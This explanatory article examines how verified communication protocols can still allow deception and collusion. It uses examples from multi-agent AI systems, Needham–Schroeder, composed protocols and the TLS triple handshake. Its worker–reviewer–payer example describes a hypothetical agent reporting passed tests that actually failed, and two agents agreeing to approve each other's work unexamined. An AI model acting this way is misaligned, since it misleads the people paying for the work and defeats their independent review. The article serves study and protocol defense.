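# Why well-formed multi-agent protocols can still permit collusion and deception

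## What a protocol is and what verifying one shows

A communication protocol is a set of rules that fixes which messages each participant may send, in what form and in what order. Web browsers, payment terminals and phone networks use protocols, and AI agents increasingly do too. These agents are programs, most of them built on a large language model, that carry out tasks for a user and hand parts of the work to one another. For more than forty years computer scientists have worked on verifying protocols, which means proving, or confirming by exhaustive search, that no exchange within the rules can break a stated requirement. A protocol can pass such a check and still allow one agent to deceive another, or two agents to work together against a third, without breaking any of its rules.

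### Roles, runs and traces

One example is a small protocol for paying for software work. It has three roles for agents to fill: a worker, a reviewer and a payer. The worker sends the reviewer a text report. The reviewer then sends the payer a verdict, either "accept" or "reject". The payer sends the worker payment if the verdict is "accept", or a notice that closes the job if it is "reject".

A message or exchange is well-formed when it has the structure and order that the protocol prescribes, whether or not its content is true. "Task done, tests passed" and "task done, tests failed" are both well-formed reports, and so is text that has nothing to do with the task.

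A run is one execution of the protocol from first message to last. An agent may take part in many runs at once, for example as a worker in one and a reviewer in another. A trace is a recorded sequence of messages and events, and it may contain several runs. Conformance means that the protocol allows everything an agent sends at the point where the agent sends it.

*A Trace Logic for Local Security Properties* builds its traces from two kinds of event. An agent either sends a message "with intended destination B" or receives a message "apparently from A". The trace records what arrived and the name it arrived under, but the analyst still has to work out who really sent it.

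### How a check works

A check starts from a model, a simplified description of each role that lists the states it can be in and what it may send or receive in each. The property to be checked is a set of acceptable traces. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) states that a system R satisfies a property Φ if Tr(R) ⊆ Φ, which means that every trace the system can produce is in the set. For example, "no payment without acceptance" is the set of all traces in which an "accept" comes before any payment in the same run.

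The analyst also needs an adversary model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker or dishonest participant can do. The standard model in computer security, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, gives the attacker control of the entire network. In *A framework for compositional verification of security protocols*, agents exchange messages through a shared buffer that the attacker controls completely. The attacker can withhold a message, replay an old one, or build a new one from whatever it has learned, but it cannot break the encryption. Secrecy in such a model means that the attacker never learns a certain value.

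Verification still has to cover every trace, and there are usually infinitely many. One way to cover them all is with a proof. *A Generic Methodology for the Modular Verification of Security Protocol Implementations* (2022) uses an invariant, a statement that must be true of every trace at every step. The proof shows first that no action by a participant or the attacker can make the invariant false, and then that the invariant implies the security property.

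Model checking replaces the proof with an automatic search through all states of a finite model for one that violates the property. If each of the payment protocol's five possible messages can be either in transit or delivered, a single run has eleven states, counting the start. The search visits all eleven and finds none in which the payer has paid without an acceptance. If it found one, the software would print the steps that lead to it, which is much of the method's appeal. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of runs. Two independent runs side by side have 121 states, and ten have about 26 billion. Analysts therefore often limit how many runs they model, but a limit of one would hide the flaw in the Needham–Schroeder authentication protocol, which appears only when two runs overlap.

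Many properties are either safety properties (nothing bad happens) or liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate both with an automated financial planner. Their safety property forbids the transaction agent from investing before the planning agent has calculated the risk. Their liveness property requires that a user's request eventually gets a response. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the liveness property is written AG(request → AF response), which means that at every point on every path, a request eventually leads to a response. However, any response satisfies the liveness property, and even a badly wrong risk calculation satisfies the safety property.

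Multiparty session types, which Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced in 2008, approach the problem from the other end. The designer writes down the whole conversation once, from above, as a global type. For the payment protocol it would look roughly like this:

```
worker → reviewer : report⟨text⟩ .
reviewer → payer : {
    accept : payer → worker : pay⟨amount⟩ . end
    reject : payer → worker : close . end
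}
```

An operation called projection then extracts a local type for each role. The worker's local type requires it to send a report and then be ready to receive either "pay" or "close". A type checker compares each agent's program with its local type before the program runs. Giannini (2022) points out in *Global Types for Asynchronous MPS* that the types can instead be used to generate monitors that watch the messages during the run.

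*Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone, 2025) lists what the method guarantees. Programs that pass never receive a kind of message they cannot handle (type safety), and they follow the conversation that the global type describes (session fidelity). Within a single session, which is one run of the protocol, they also never reach a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. Agents that take part in two sessions at once can still block each other.

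The payment protocol shows why this is useful. If the designer had forgotten the closing notice, the worker would wait forever after a "reject" for a message that nobody would send. Projection fails on that version because no single local type describes the worker's behavior in both branches, so the designer learns of the mistake before any agent starts work.

Even guarantees about form depend on details that people can get wrong. Tirore and colleagues found that a central theorem of the original theory does not hold as originally stated. In their counterexample, three roles share message queues, so one role can read a later message before another has read the earlier one. They added a restriction that excludes such cases and checked the repaired proof with the proof assistant Coq. The counterexample does not arise in most later versions of the theory, which give each pair of roles its own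 queue.

One message in the same example carries a boolean, a value that is either true or false. The type guarantees that the receiver gets a boolean, but not that the value is correct.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) makes this distinction explicit for agents built on language models. Its language treats every call to a model, a tool or a human as an opaque function with typed inputs and outputs. It derives a program for each agent from one global workflow, adding the control messages agents need to know which branch another agent has chosen. Bollig, Függer and Nowak prove that the derived programs follow the workflow and never deadlock, and every result is machine-checked. The guarantee does not cover "the correctness of LLM outputs, tool results, or overall task success".

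In one of their examples, a planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, a human reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator, which assembles the final answer, while an executor may already be carrying out the plan. The guarantees cover both branches equally, so a planner that always decides against review still conforms to the protocol. A designer can write a stricter workflow in which the action must wait for human approval, and the derived programs will preserve that order, but the approval itself remains an opaque function.

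### What A2A and MCP prescribe

Two protocols for AI agents come up often. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an A2A exchange. The client, the agent that wants something done, fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file that gives its skills, its address and the login it requires. The client authenticates and sends a message. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, which moves through defined states such as SUBMITTED and WORKING until it ends as COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED. Results come back as artifacts, such as documents. Software enforces some of this order. Under version 1.0, a message to a finished task produces an error, and so does a status update that precedes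 its task (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

MCP prescribes much less of a conversation. The July 2026 release dropped the opening handshake that older descriptions still include (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. To use a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result or asks for more input.

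Neither protocol guarantees that a result is true. An A2A client sees only what the remote agent chooses to return, not its reasoning, memory or tools, so the status COMPLETED is the remote agent's own description of its work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, one company that uses A2A reports that the protocol carries too little provenance for a second person to check an answer. Free text makes it harder even to assign types to messages. Zhang (2026), in *A brief introduction to the MCP & A2A Protocols*, asks whether session types matter for such agents at all, given that the participants are not fixed in advance and a message's type may be implicit in the meaning of its text.

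### Three executions with the same messages

Back to the worker, the reviewer and the payer. The worker sends "task done, tests passed", the reviewer answers "accept", and the payer pays. At least three different things may have happened:

1. The worker finished the task and the tests passed. The reviewer ran them again, got the same result and accepted.
2. The worker ran the tests, saw several fail, and reported that they had passed. The reviewer found the report plausible and accepted it.
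3. The worker and the reviewer had agreed to approve each other's work whenever one of them reviewed the other. The reviewer accepted without opening the code.

All three executions pass. The model checker finds no payment without an acceptance, the session types match, and every message is well-formed. Checking a different property would not distinguish the executions as long as the trace contains only these three messages. A property is a set of traces, and all three executions produce the same trace, so any property that rejects the liar's execution rejects all three, including the honest worker's.

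The second execution contains deception, which means causing another agent to believe something the sender has reason to think false. The worker had seen the failures. The reviewer passed the falsehood on to the payer, but nothing it had seen contradicted the report, so it made an honest, though perhaps careless, error. If the worker had tested yesterday's version of the code by mistake, seen every test pass and said so, the report would be just as false and the trace would be the same. The lie differs from the mistake in the information the worker had when it wrote the report.

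The third execution is an example of collusion, which is coordination among agents that benefits them and defeats the purpose of the protocol. The payer included a reviewer to get a second, independent look at the work, and the pact removes that check. The reviewer benefits in another run, when the two agents have swapped roles. The tests may well have passed, so collusion does not require a false report, although the reviewer deceives the payer if "accept" is supposed to mean that someone looked at the work.

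Published definitions of collusion differ on what colluders must circumvent. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination that departs from the designer's "intended rules". Read narrowly, this excludes the third execution, since no agent broke a rule of the protocol. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes the third execution because it says colluders may also circumvent the designer's "intended objectives". Both definitions require secrecy. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, use the narrower term "secret collusion" for covert coordination that may not be visible in the agents' transcripts. Secrecy affects how hard a pact is to find, but the payer loses the independent review even if the two agents made their pact in plain English on a channel that nobody reads.

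Intent is harder to judge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that simple systems such as trading algorithms may be hard to describe as intending to collude, and that the usual distinction between explicit collusion, which involves communication, and tacit collusion, which does not, may break down for AI agents. Two agents' decisions can also become correlated through a common cause. If the worker and the reviewer run on the same language model and both overlook the same bug, their agreement looks like collusion from outside, but it is an honest error because neither is coordinating with the other for gain.

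A richer model can separate some of these cases by also recording test outcomes in the trace and checking the property that a worker reports success only after the tests have passed. If the model allows the worker to send any report, the search finds a false report of success. If the model assumes an honest worker, the property holds, but only for honest workers. In a running system, something other than the worker has to record the outcome, so the guarantee also depends on trusting that component to record it accurately.

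A verification result therefore applies only to the model, property and adversary that somebody specified. The original check of the payment protocol used a model without test results, a property about message order, and no dishonest participant. Adding a Dolev–Yao attacker on the network would not have exposed the second or third execution, because every message in them arrived unaltered from the agent whose name it carried. The richer check also misses the pact in the third execution whenever the tests happen to pass, because it covers the worker's report but not whether the reviewer looked at the code.

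## An authentication protocol broken by combining two runs

The trouble in the payment example came from things the agents knew and did outside the protocol. The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol fails differently. It is an authentication protocol, meant to let two parties on a network confirm each other's identity, but a dishonest participant can make one of them confirm the wrong identity while both honest agents obey every rule. Needham and Schroeder (1978) designed it in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* for networks that may have no central record of their users. When Lowe (1995) published the attack in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, the protocol was seventeen years old and had a published proof.

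### Three messages and two nonces

Public-key encryption gives each participant a pair of keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the owner's secret key can decrypt that message. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a participant generates for a single run. If Alice encrypts a new nonce with Bob's public key and later gets the same number back, she can infer that someone with Bob's secret key has decrypted her message.

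The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and Lowe set these aside by assuming that the participants already have each other's keys. The other three do the authentication:

```
1.  Alice → Bob :  { Na, Alice }   encrypted for Bob
2.  Bob → Alice :  { Na, Nb }      encrypted for Alice
3.  Alice → Bob :  { Nb }          encrypted for Bob
```

Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's. The first message gives Bob Na and a name, but he can't trust either yet because anyone can encrypt a message with his public key. In the second message, he returns Na along with Nb. Alice should now be able to conclude that she is talking to Bob, because only Bob could have decrypted the first message and found Na. She then sends Nb back, and Bob should be able to conclude that he is talking to Alice, because only she could have decrypted the second message. Cortier's *Description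 of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* adds a goal of confidentiality, which is that only Alice and Bob should know Nb.

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that are unlikely to show up in normal operation, and they asked for techniques to verify such protocols.

### An attacker with an account

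Needham and Schroeder assumed an attacker with a computer on every communication path, who could copy, alter, replay or invent messages. Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) gave the attacker the same control over the network and also made him "a legitimate user of the network", with a name and keys like anyone else's. He can start a run with any other user, and other users can start runs with him.

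The first example in their paper shows how an attacker with an account can obtain a secret meant for someone else. Alice sends Bob a secret text encrypted with Bob's key, leaving both their names unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by sending the text back, encrypted with the sender's key. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob follows the rules and returns the secret encrypted with the attacker's key.

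Moving the sender's name inside the encryption fixes this, and Dolev and Yao proved that version secure. They then added another layer of encryption, which made the protocol insecure again because the attacker can get Alice to remove the layers in two further runs.

Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) warned that a dishonest user may start runs with other users "in order to use their responses", so the idea behind Lowe's attack was in print thirteen years before he applied it to this protocol. Dolev and Yao's algorithms did not cover the case because they handled only protocols built from encryption, decryption and names, without nonces, and tested only whether a text stayed secret.

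### What the belief logic concluded

Needham himself later helped to analyze the protocol. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) sets out a method, now called BAN logic after their initials, for tracking what each participant is entitled to believe. The analyst rewrites every message as a statement, lists what the participants believe at the start, and applies rules of inference. Under one rule, if Alice believes that she shares a secret with Bob alone, and a message arrives with that secret as its proof of origin, she may believe that Bob sent it. Under another, if she also believes that the message is new, she may believe that Bob still believes what he said in it.

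The rules give the result the designers wanted for the public-key protocol. Alice and Bob each end up with the other's public key and a secret number, and each believes the other accepts that number as known only to the two of them. Burrows and colleagues suggested that the pair could keep using the numbers to prove who sent a message, so that Bob could attribute to Alice any message that contained Na and was encrypted with his key. Their analysis also found a real weakness in the messages that fetch the keys. Nothing in those messages shows that a key is current, so an attacker could replay an old key that he had compromised.

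Lowe later called this an incorrect proof. It may be fairer to call it a proof about a more benign situation. Burrows and colleagues were open that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants, ignored concurrency, and assumed that every sender believed what it sent. In *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, Syverson and Cervesato (2001) credit the logic with great success in uncovering flaws and describe it as deriving the beliefs of honest participants who execute the protocol correctly.

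Burrows and colleagues' most important starting assumption is that Bob believes Nb, the number he has just generated, is a secret between himself and Alice. Lowe's attack makes that belief false, so the derivation assumes something it needed to establish. Meadows similarly argues in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that the logic misses the attack because it relies on participants not to divulge secrets.

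### The attack, message by message

The attack needs a third participant, Charlie, who has his own name and keys and can intercept messages. Alice starts a run with him for some ordinary reason. Charlie uses her first message to open a second run with Bob in her name.

```
run 1   Alice → Charlie             { Na, Alice }   encrypted for Charlie
run 2   Charlie as Alice → Bob      { Na, Alice }   encrypted for Bob
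run 2   Bob → Alice (intercepted)   { Na, Nb }      encrypted for Alice
run 1   Charlie → Alice             { Na, Nb }      encrypted for Alice
run 1   Alice → Charlie             { Nb }          encrypted for Charlie
run 2   Charlie as Alice → Bob      { Nb }          encrypted for Bob
```

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, as its recipient should, and learns Na. He encrypts the same contents with Bob's key and sends them to Bob. To Bob, this looks like a request from Alice, so he replies with Na and a new number, Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie intercepts the reply but cannot read it. He needs Nb to finish the run with Bob, and only Alice can extract it.

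So he forwards the message to her unchanged, as his own reply in run 1. Alice expects a message containing Na and one other number, and this one fits. She decrypts it, finds her nonce, assumes Nb is Charlie's, and sends Nb back encrypted for Charlie. He can now read Nb and send it to Bob, who concludes that he has completed a run with Alice.

All six messages are well-formed. Each has the prescribed parts and the right kind of encryption, and each arrives when its receiver expects a message of that kind. Alice and Bob both follow the protocol throughout. Only Charlie breaks the rules, by using Alice's name and passing off Bob's message as his own, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell. The three messages that Bob sends and receives look just like those of an honest run with Alice.

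Bob makes a mistaken inference that the designers built into the protocol. He correctly reasons that only Alice could have decrypted his message, but wrongly concludes that she decrypted it for him. In the terms of this report, Charlie has deceived Bob with the help of Alice, an honest agent who does not know that Bob is involved.

The damage depends on what Bob does next. If he accepts the two nonces as proof of origin, as Burrows and colleagues proposed, Charlie can keep sending messages in Alice's name. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank that receives an instruction, with both nonces attached, to move £1000 from Alice's account to Charlie's. Meadows notes that if Bob instead requires a digital signature on later messages, Charlie cannot forge one, but Bob still wrongly believes that Alice started a conversation with him. In either case, Charlie cannot read what Bob encrypts for Alice.

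### The missing name

In Lowe's repair, Bob adds his own name to the second message, which becomes { Na, Nb, Bob }, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can still intercept this message and forward it to Alice. But Alice believes she is in a run with Charlie, so she expects his name and stops when she finds Bob's. Charlie cannot change the name because he cannot open the message.

Lowe presents this as an instance of a design principle that Needham and Martín Abadi put forward in 1994, that a message should include a person's name when its meaning depends on who that person is. Needham and Schroeder had already applied the idea elsewhere in their 1978 paper. They explain that the key server's reply to Alice has to name the person she asked about, because otherwise an attacker could alter her request and leave her talking to the wrong party without knowing it. They did not take the same precaution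 with Bob's reply.

In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. The proof came in his next paper.

### Searching a small system with FDR

Lowe's 1996 paper *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed that software could find the attack by itself. FDR is a model checker for CSP, a notation for describing communicating processes. It takes a description of the system and a description of the permitted behavior, and compares their traces.

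The system consisted of Alice as the initiator, Bob as the responder, and an intruder. Alice and Bob had one nonce each, so each could take part in only one run. Lowe gave the intruder only general powers like those of the Dolev–Yao attacker, which include replaying an encrypted message that he cannot read, and wrote no attack into the model. The intruder was also a user of the network, so Alice could choose to start her run with him.

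To state the requirements, Lowe added events that mark when an honest agent believes it is in a run with a given partner and when it commits to a session with that partner. The first requirement is that Alice commits to a session with Bob only if Bob has been in a run with her, which FDR confirmed. The second is that Bob commits to a session with Alice only if she has been in a run with him. FDR found a trace of eight events after which Bob can commit to a session with Alice, although the only run she has started is with the intruder. Six of the events are the messages of the attack, and the other two record Alice's decision to contact the intruder.

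With Bob's name added to the second message, FDR found no attack on either property. This result covered only a system in which two honest agents take part in one run each. A real network has many agents and many runs, and the same agent may be an initiator in one run and a responder in another. To extend the result to larger systems, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on one would imply an attack on the small system.

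For the proof, suppose an intruder is posing as Alice and has to answer Bob's nonce challenge by returning Nb. He cannot decrypt Bob's message, so he must get someone else to do it, and the only way is to replay the encrypted part as the second message of another run. The initiator of that run has to be Alice, because the message is encrypted with her key, and she has to believe she is talking to Bob, because the message contains his name. Alice is therefore really in a run with Bob, so Bob has authenticated her correctly. The argument fails for the original protocol because the message does not contain Bob's name, so Alice might believe she is talking to anyone.

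Lowe also proved that several colluding intruders are no stronger than one, as long as honest agents behave the same way whatever the values of the nonces they receive. Under that condition, any successful attack by intruders with different names, keys and nonces still works if they are all renamed as a single intruder, so a model needs only one.

This is reassuring, but it concerns what outsiders can do to a run between two honest agents. It doesn't protect Bob if Alice is one of the colluders. Burrows and colleagues had already observed that no protocol they studied is designed to deal with malice by one of the two principals, either of whom could reveal its keys to a third party.

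The result also depends on idealized encryption. Lowe assumed that nobody can guess a key or alter an encrypted message before replaying it, and he pointed out that the second assumption can fail. Under cipher block chaining, a common technique, an attacker can sometimes cut an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages, which the proof does not cover. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure with a real cryptographic implementation.

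Such idealizations can hide serious faults. Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls verifying a different authentication protocol whose designers had used exclusive-or, a simple bitwise operation, in place of encryption. He had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, so he modeled it as ideal encryption and proved the protocol correct. The real version was completely broken, because any one participant who cheated could obtain every session key handed out in that run.

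### Searching backward from the failure

Meadows analyzed the same protocol with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a tool built at the US Naval Research Laboratory for cryptographic protocols. FDR searches forward from the initial state through a fixed number of runs. The Analyzer starts from an insecure final state, such as Bob accepting a nonce from Alice that she never meant for him, and searches backward through every state that could have led to it. Because it doesn't limit the number of runs, the search space is infinite, and the user has to prove lemmas that rule out whole classes of states as unreachable.

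The Analyzer reproduced Lowe's attack and confirmed the repair without relying on his hand proof. Using a version of the repaired protocol close to Lowe's, it verified the initiator's side in a little under two minutes with 57 states, and the responder's in about four and a half minutes with 128 states. FDR took about thirty seconds and 251 states for each. On the original protocol, the Analyzer never completed its search for ways to deceive the responder, because the number of states grew too large. Meadows concluded that her tool was better at proving and Lowe's approach was better at searching, and she proposed combining them.

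She also found attacks that FDR had not, because her model included the messages that fetch public keys and she did not assume that a participant can tell a nonce from a name. In one attack, the intruder intercepts Bob's message containing the two nonces and presents it to Alice as the opening message of a new run. Alice reads Nb as the caller's name and asks the server, in plain text, for that caller's public key, which reveals Nb to the intruder.

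Many specialists discount attacks of this sort. Paulson calls some published attacks "bogus", such as those in which two nonces fill a field meant for one, because real fields have fixed lengths. Meadows herself said that proper formatting is usually considered enough to prevent such confusion, and that her results show where a protocol depends on it. If every agent strictly checks that each field holds the right kind of item, the attacks that confuse names with nonces fail, but Lowe's attack still works because every item in it is of the right kind.

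### A flaw or a change of assumptions

Not everyone accepted that Lowe had broken the protocol. Paulson, who knew Needham, reports that Needham was "jolly annoyed", as were other senior security researchers. They objected that the attack begins with Alice choosing to talk to a criminal. The 1978 paper gives the attacker control of the network but not an identity on it, and its stated aim is to serve "principals that choose to communicate securely". On this reading, the protocol fails only in the Dolev–Yao model, which came five years later. Paulson concludes that the protocol is correct by its own design criteria.

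The 1978 paper supports this only in part. After the phrase about principals who choose to communicate securely, Needham and Schroeder say that they have not considered how to force all communication to be secure, or how to prevent particular principals from communicating, so the phrase may mean only that using the protocol is voluntary. They also did not expect every part of the network to behave well, since elsewhere in the paper they take care that a "shoddy" authentication server cannot harm the clients of other servers.

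The objection also puts the burden on the wrong person, because Alice chose to talk to Charlie, but he deceives Bob, who had no dealings with him and no way to know that Alice did. Even if every participant were honest, a thief who stole Charlie's secret key could carry out the same attack. Paulson is right that the protocol can be correct under one adversary model and broken under another. But a large network cannot guarantee that all its users are honest and have kept their keys safe. For such a network, the missing name is a flaw regardless of what the designers intended, and it is easy to fix.

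Checking a single run between honest participants could not have found the problem. In such a run Alice sends Na to Bob, Bob returns it with Nb, Alice sends Nb back, and each correctly identifies the other. Giving an outsider control of the network would not expose the problem either, because every nonce is encrypted with an honest agent's key and the outsider cannot read any of them. Adding more runs between honest agents does not change this. If a dishonest Charlie takes part in a single run with Alice, he learns her nonce, but the model has no Bob for him to deceive.

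The attack appears only when the model includes both a dishonest participant and a second run. In other attacks, the second run may even be of a different protocol. Lowe's system was just large enough to include both. Alice and Bob each took part in one run, as they would have in the simplest possible check, but their runs were different, and the intruder took part in both.

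## Protocols that are secure alone and insecure together

Lowe's attack combined two runs of one protocol. Runs of different protocols can interfere similarly if the participants use the same keys for both, as they often do. Computer scientists use the term "composition" for running several protocols, or several runs of one, together so that they share keys, participants or software. Cortier and Delaune (2008) point out in *Safely composing security protocols* that an internet user usually runs several protocols at once under the same identity. Even a protocol proven secure against a fully active attacker may lose its guarantee in that setting, because the proof covered only what participants do with their keys under that protocol's own rules.

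### A reply that gives away a secret

Cortier and Delaune give an example with two very small protocols:

```
protocol 1   Alice → Bob :  { s }     encrypted for Bob

protocol 2   Alice → Bob :  { Na }    encrypted for Bob
             Bob → Alice :  Na        not encrypted
```

Protocol 1 delivers a secret, s, that only Bob can decrypt, so s stays secret even if an attacker controls the network. Protocol 2 uses a nonce to let Alice check that Bob is there, as Needham–Schroeder does. In Protocol 2, the nonce doesn't need to stay secret afterwards, so Bob can return it unencrypted.

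If Bob uses the same pair of keys for both protocols, an attacker can copy the encrypted s from protocol 1 and send it to him as the opening message of protocol 2. Bob decrypts it, mistakes s for a nonce and sends it back unencrypted. He has revealed the secret while following both protocols correctly, and an analyst who looks only at protocol 1 will find nothing wrong with it. Dolev and Yao's 1983 example also depended on a reply from Bob, but that reply was part of the protocol under study, so an analyst could find the flaw by examining that protocol alone.

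Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998) generalized this kind of interference in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*. They showed that, given a secure protocol, an attacker can design a second one that is also secure by itself but breaks the first when both use the same keys. As in the example above, a protocol that relies on a key also relies on the key's owner not to do certain things with it, such as decrypting a stranger's message and publishing the contents. The second protocol gives the owner an innocent reason to do one of those things. It can still meet all its own goals because they don't include keeping the first protocol's secrets.

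Canetti, Meadows and Syverson (2002) note in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* that the result requires the two protocols to share some secret information. Honest participants must also be willing to run the second protocol. Canetti and colleagues concede that the general construction does not always give a realistic protocol, although Kelsey and colleagues found many realistic examples.

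Kelsey described the attack on a cryptography mailing list that April, and admitted that he had trouble finding existing cases until people at the workshop gave him several. Keromytis (1997), in *Re: chosen protocol attack*, replied that it sounded a lot like an interleaving attack, in which the attacker mixes messages from several runs of one protocol. The mechanisms are similar, but a chosen protocol attack is harder to check for. An analyst can find an interleaving attack by modeling more runs of a protocol whose rules are already known, but ruling out a chosen protocol attack by searching would mean modeling every protocol that anyone might later run with the same keys.

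Making the first protocol stricter does not remove the problem. Canetti and colleagues take a series of protocols that meet increasingly strong requirements and show how an attacker can defeat each one using something ordinary in its environment. The last protocol meets a requirement called extensible-fail-stop, under which a protocol halts when an attacker interferes with its messages. It still fails when it runs beside a harmless-looking protocol in which one party answers another's challenge. Canetti and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing security requires restricting the environment as well as the protocol. They define the environment as the attacker, the applications that use the protocol, the functions it depends on, and any similar protocols running beside it.

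### How often published protocols interfere

Cremers (2006), in *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, studied 30 protocols from the research literature, none of them designed to be malicious, and tested whether new attacks become possible when two or more of them share key structures and run in the same environment. New attacks became possible for 23 of the 30.

That figure measures how fragile the protocols are under an unfavorable assumption, not how many real systems are broken. Participants who used separate keys for each protocol would be safe from these attacks. But the protocols in the survey were neither obscure nor carelessly designed, and they included Needham–Schroeder and Lowe's repaired version of it.

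In *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade later rechecked combinations from the survey. They used the Tamarin prover instead of Cremers's tool, Scyther, and got the same results. They tested secrecy and two forms of authentication, agreement and synchronization. Agreement requires that if Alice finishes a run apparently with Bob, then Bob has run the protocol with her and the two have the same values. Synchronization also requires that every message was sent and received in the prescribed order.

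Lowe's repaired protocol passed all eight checks when run alone. When it shared keys with an authentication protocol called SPLICE/AS, authentication still held, but the attacker could learn Bob's nonce, which the repaired protocol is supposed to keep secret. SPLICE/AS fails every check that applies to it even when run alone. The result therefore shows that a protocol that passes every check alone can lose a security property when it shares keys with a weak one, but not that two sound protocols can harm each other.

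A better example is the pair of protocols APG.2 and APG.3, which rely on a trusted server that shares a secret key with each participant. Blot and colleagues considered the modest authentication property that if one party believes a nonce came from the other, it did. Each protocol has this property alone, but APG.3 loses it when the two run together.

In one of the attacks, Alice starts a run of APG.3 with Bob by sending a nonce. The attacker intercepts it and, posing as Bob, sends the same nonce back to her to open a run of APG.2. As the responder in APG.2, Alice encrypts that nonce, a second nonce and Bob's name with the key she shares with the server. The attacker intercepts this message and returns it to her in the APG.3 run, where she is waiting for a message of exactly that form from the server. She concludes that the server has vouched for Bob, although she has answered her own challenge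 and Bob may not even be online.

An earlier study had already found some of these attacks by hand. Tamarin found them too, along with others on the same pairs of protocols. It also showed that one protocol in the earlier study failed every property by itself, so its failure in combination was not evidence of interference. Like some of the attacks Meadows found, several of the other attacks depend on confusing one kind of data with another. Two of these disappeared when Blot and colleagues blocked such confusion, but the attacks on APG.3 with APG.2 did not depend on it.

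Checking combinations one at a time is slow. Tamarin took four seconds to prove one secrecy property of a protocol called APG.4 in isolation. With APG.6 running beside it, the same check took almost an hour and a half and found an attack. There are also many combinations to check, since thirty protocols form 435 pairs, as well as groups of three or more.

### The triple handshake

TLS, formerly SSL, encrypts the traffic between browsers and websites. It is the most widely used security protocol on the internet, and it has failed in composition more than once.

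Canetti and colleagues describe a case from a very early version of SSL, which let a client prove its identity by signing the session key together with a challenge from the server. The signature did not cover the strength of the encryption, or whether the client was opening a new session or reconnecting to an old one. This version also allowed weak encryption for export. An attacker who broke a weak key quickly enough could use the same key to open a new, strongly encrypted session in the client's name. When the server sent its challenge, the attacker passed it to the client, which was reconnecting to the old session at that moment and so signed it. The server might then give the attacker privileges that it reserved for clients with strong encryption. Canetti and colleagues observe that nobody would have found this attack by analyzing connection and reconnection separately.

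Later versions added signed hashes (short digests) of all the messages sent so far. The signatures mattered because if the client had authenticated the hashes with the session key instead, an attacker who had broken that key could have forged them.

Researchers described a more complicated failure, the triple handshake, in 2014. It involves three parts of TLS. In a full handshake, the server presents a certificate that identifies it, and both sides compute a master secret, from which they derive their encryption keys. Resumption is a shortcut for a returning client, in which both sides only show that they still have the master secret. Renegotiation is a new handshake inside an existing connection, which a server might request when a visitor reaches a page that requires the client to present a certificate too.

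Researchers had already found an attack on renegotiation in 2009. An attacker could open a connection to a server, send it data, and then pass off an honest client's handshake as a renegotiation of that connection. The server would then attribute the attacker's data to the client. The repair tied each renegotiation to the closing messages of the previous handshake, so that a client and a server would notice if their records of earlier handshakes differed.

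The triple handshake gets around that repair by giving them the same history. It again requires a dishonest participant, whom the client contacts voluntarily:

1. The client makes a full handshake with Charlie's server. At the same time Charlie makes one with an honest server, and he relays the random values so that both sessions end up with the same master secret.
2. The client resumes its session with Charlie, who forwards the messages unchanged to the honest server. Resumption depends on the master secret and mentions no identities, so it succeeds on both sides. The two connections now have identical message records.
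3. The honest server asks to renegotiate and requests the client's certificate. Charlie forwards the request and the reply. The check added after 2009 compares the closing messages of the previous handshake, which match, and the server accepts the client as the party at the other end of Charlie's connection.

The parts relied on the assumption that a master secret belongs to one session between one client and one server. Nothing in the full handshake guaranteed this. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, give the formula that TLS used and replace it. In simplified form:

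```
old   master secret = PRF( shared secret value, client's random number + server's random number )
new   master secret = PRF( shared secret value, hash of the handshake messages )
```

A PRF is a function whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the secret input. The old formula did not include a certificate, so the master secret was the same in both sessions even though Charlie sent the client his own certificate and the honest server sent Charlie a different one. The new formula, like Lowe's repair, adds the missing identity. The two sessions have different certificates in their messages, so their master secrets differ and the resumption in the second step fails. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, derives its keys from the record of the handshake and has no renegotiation.

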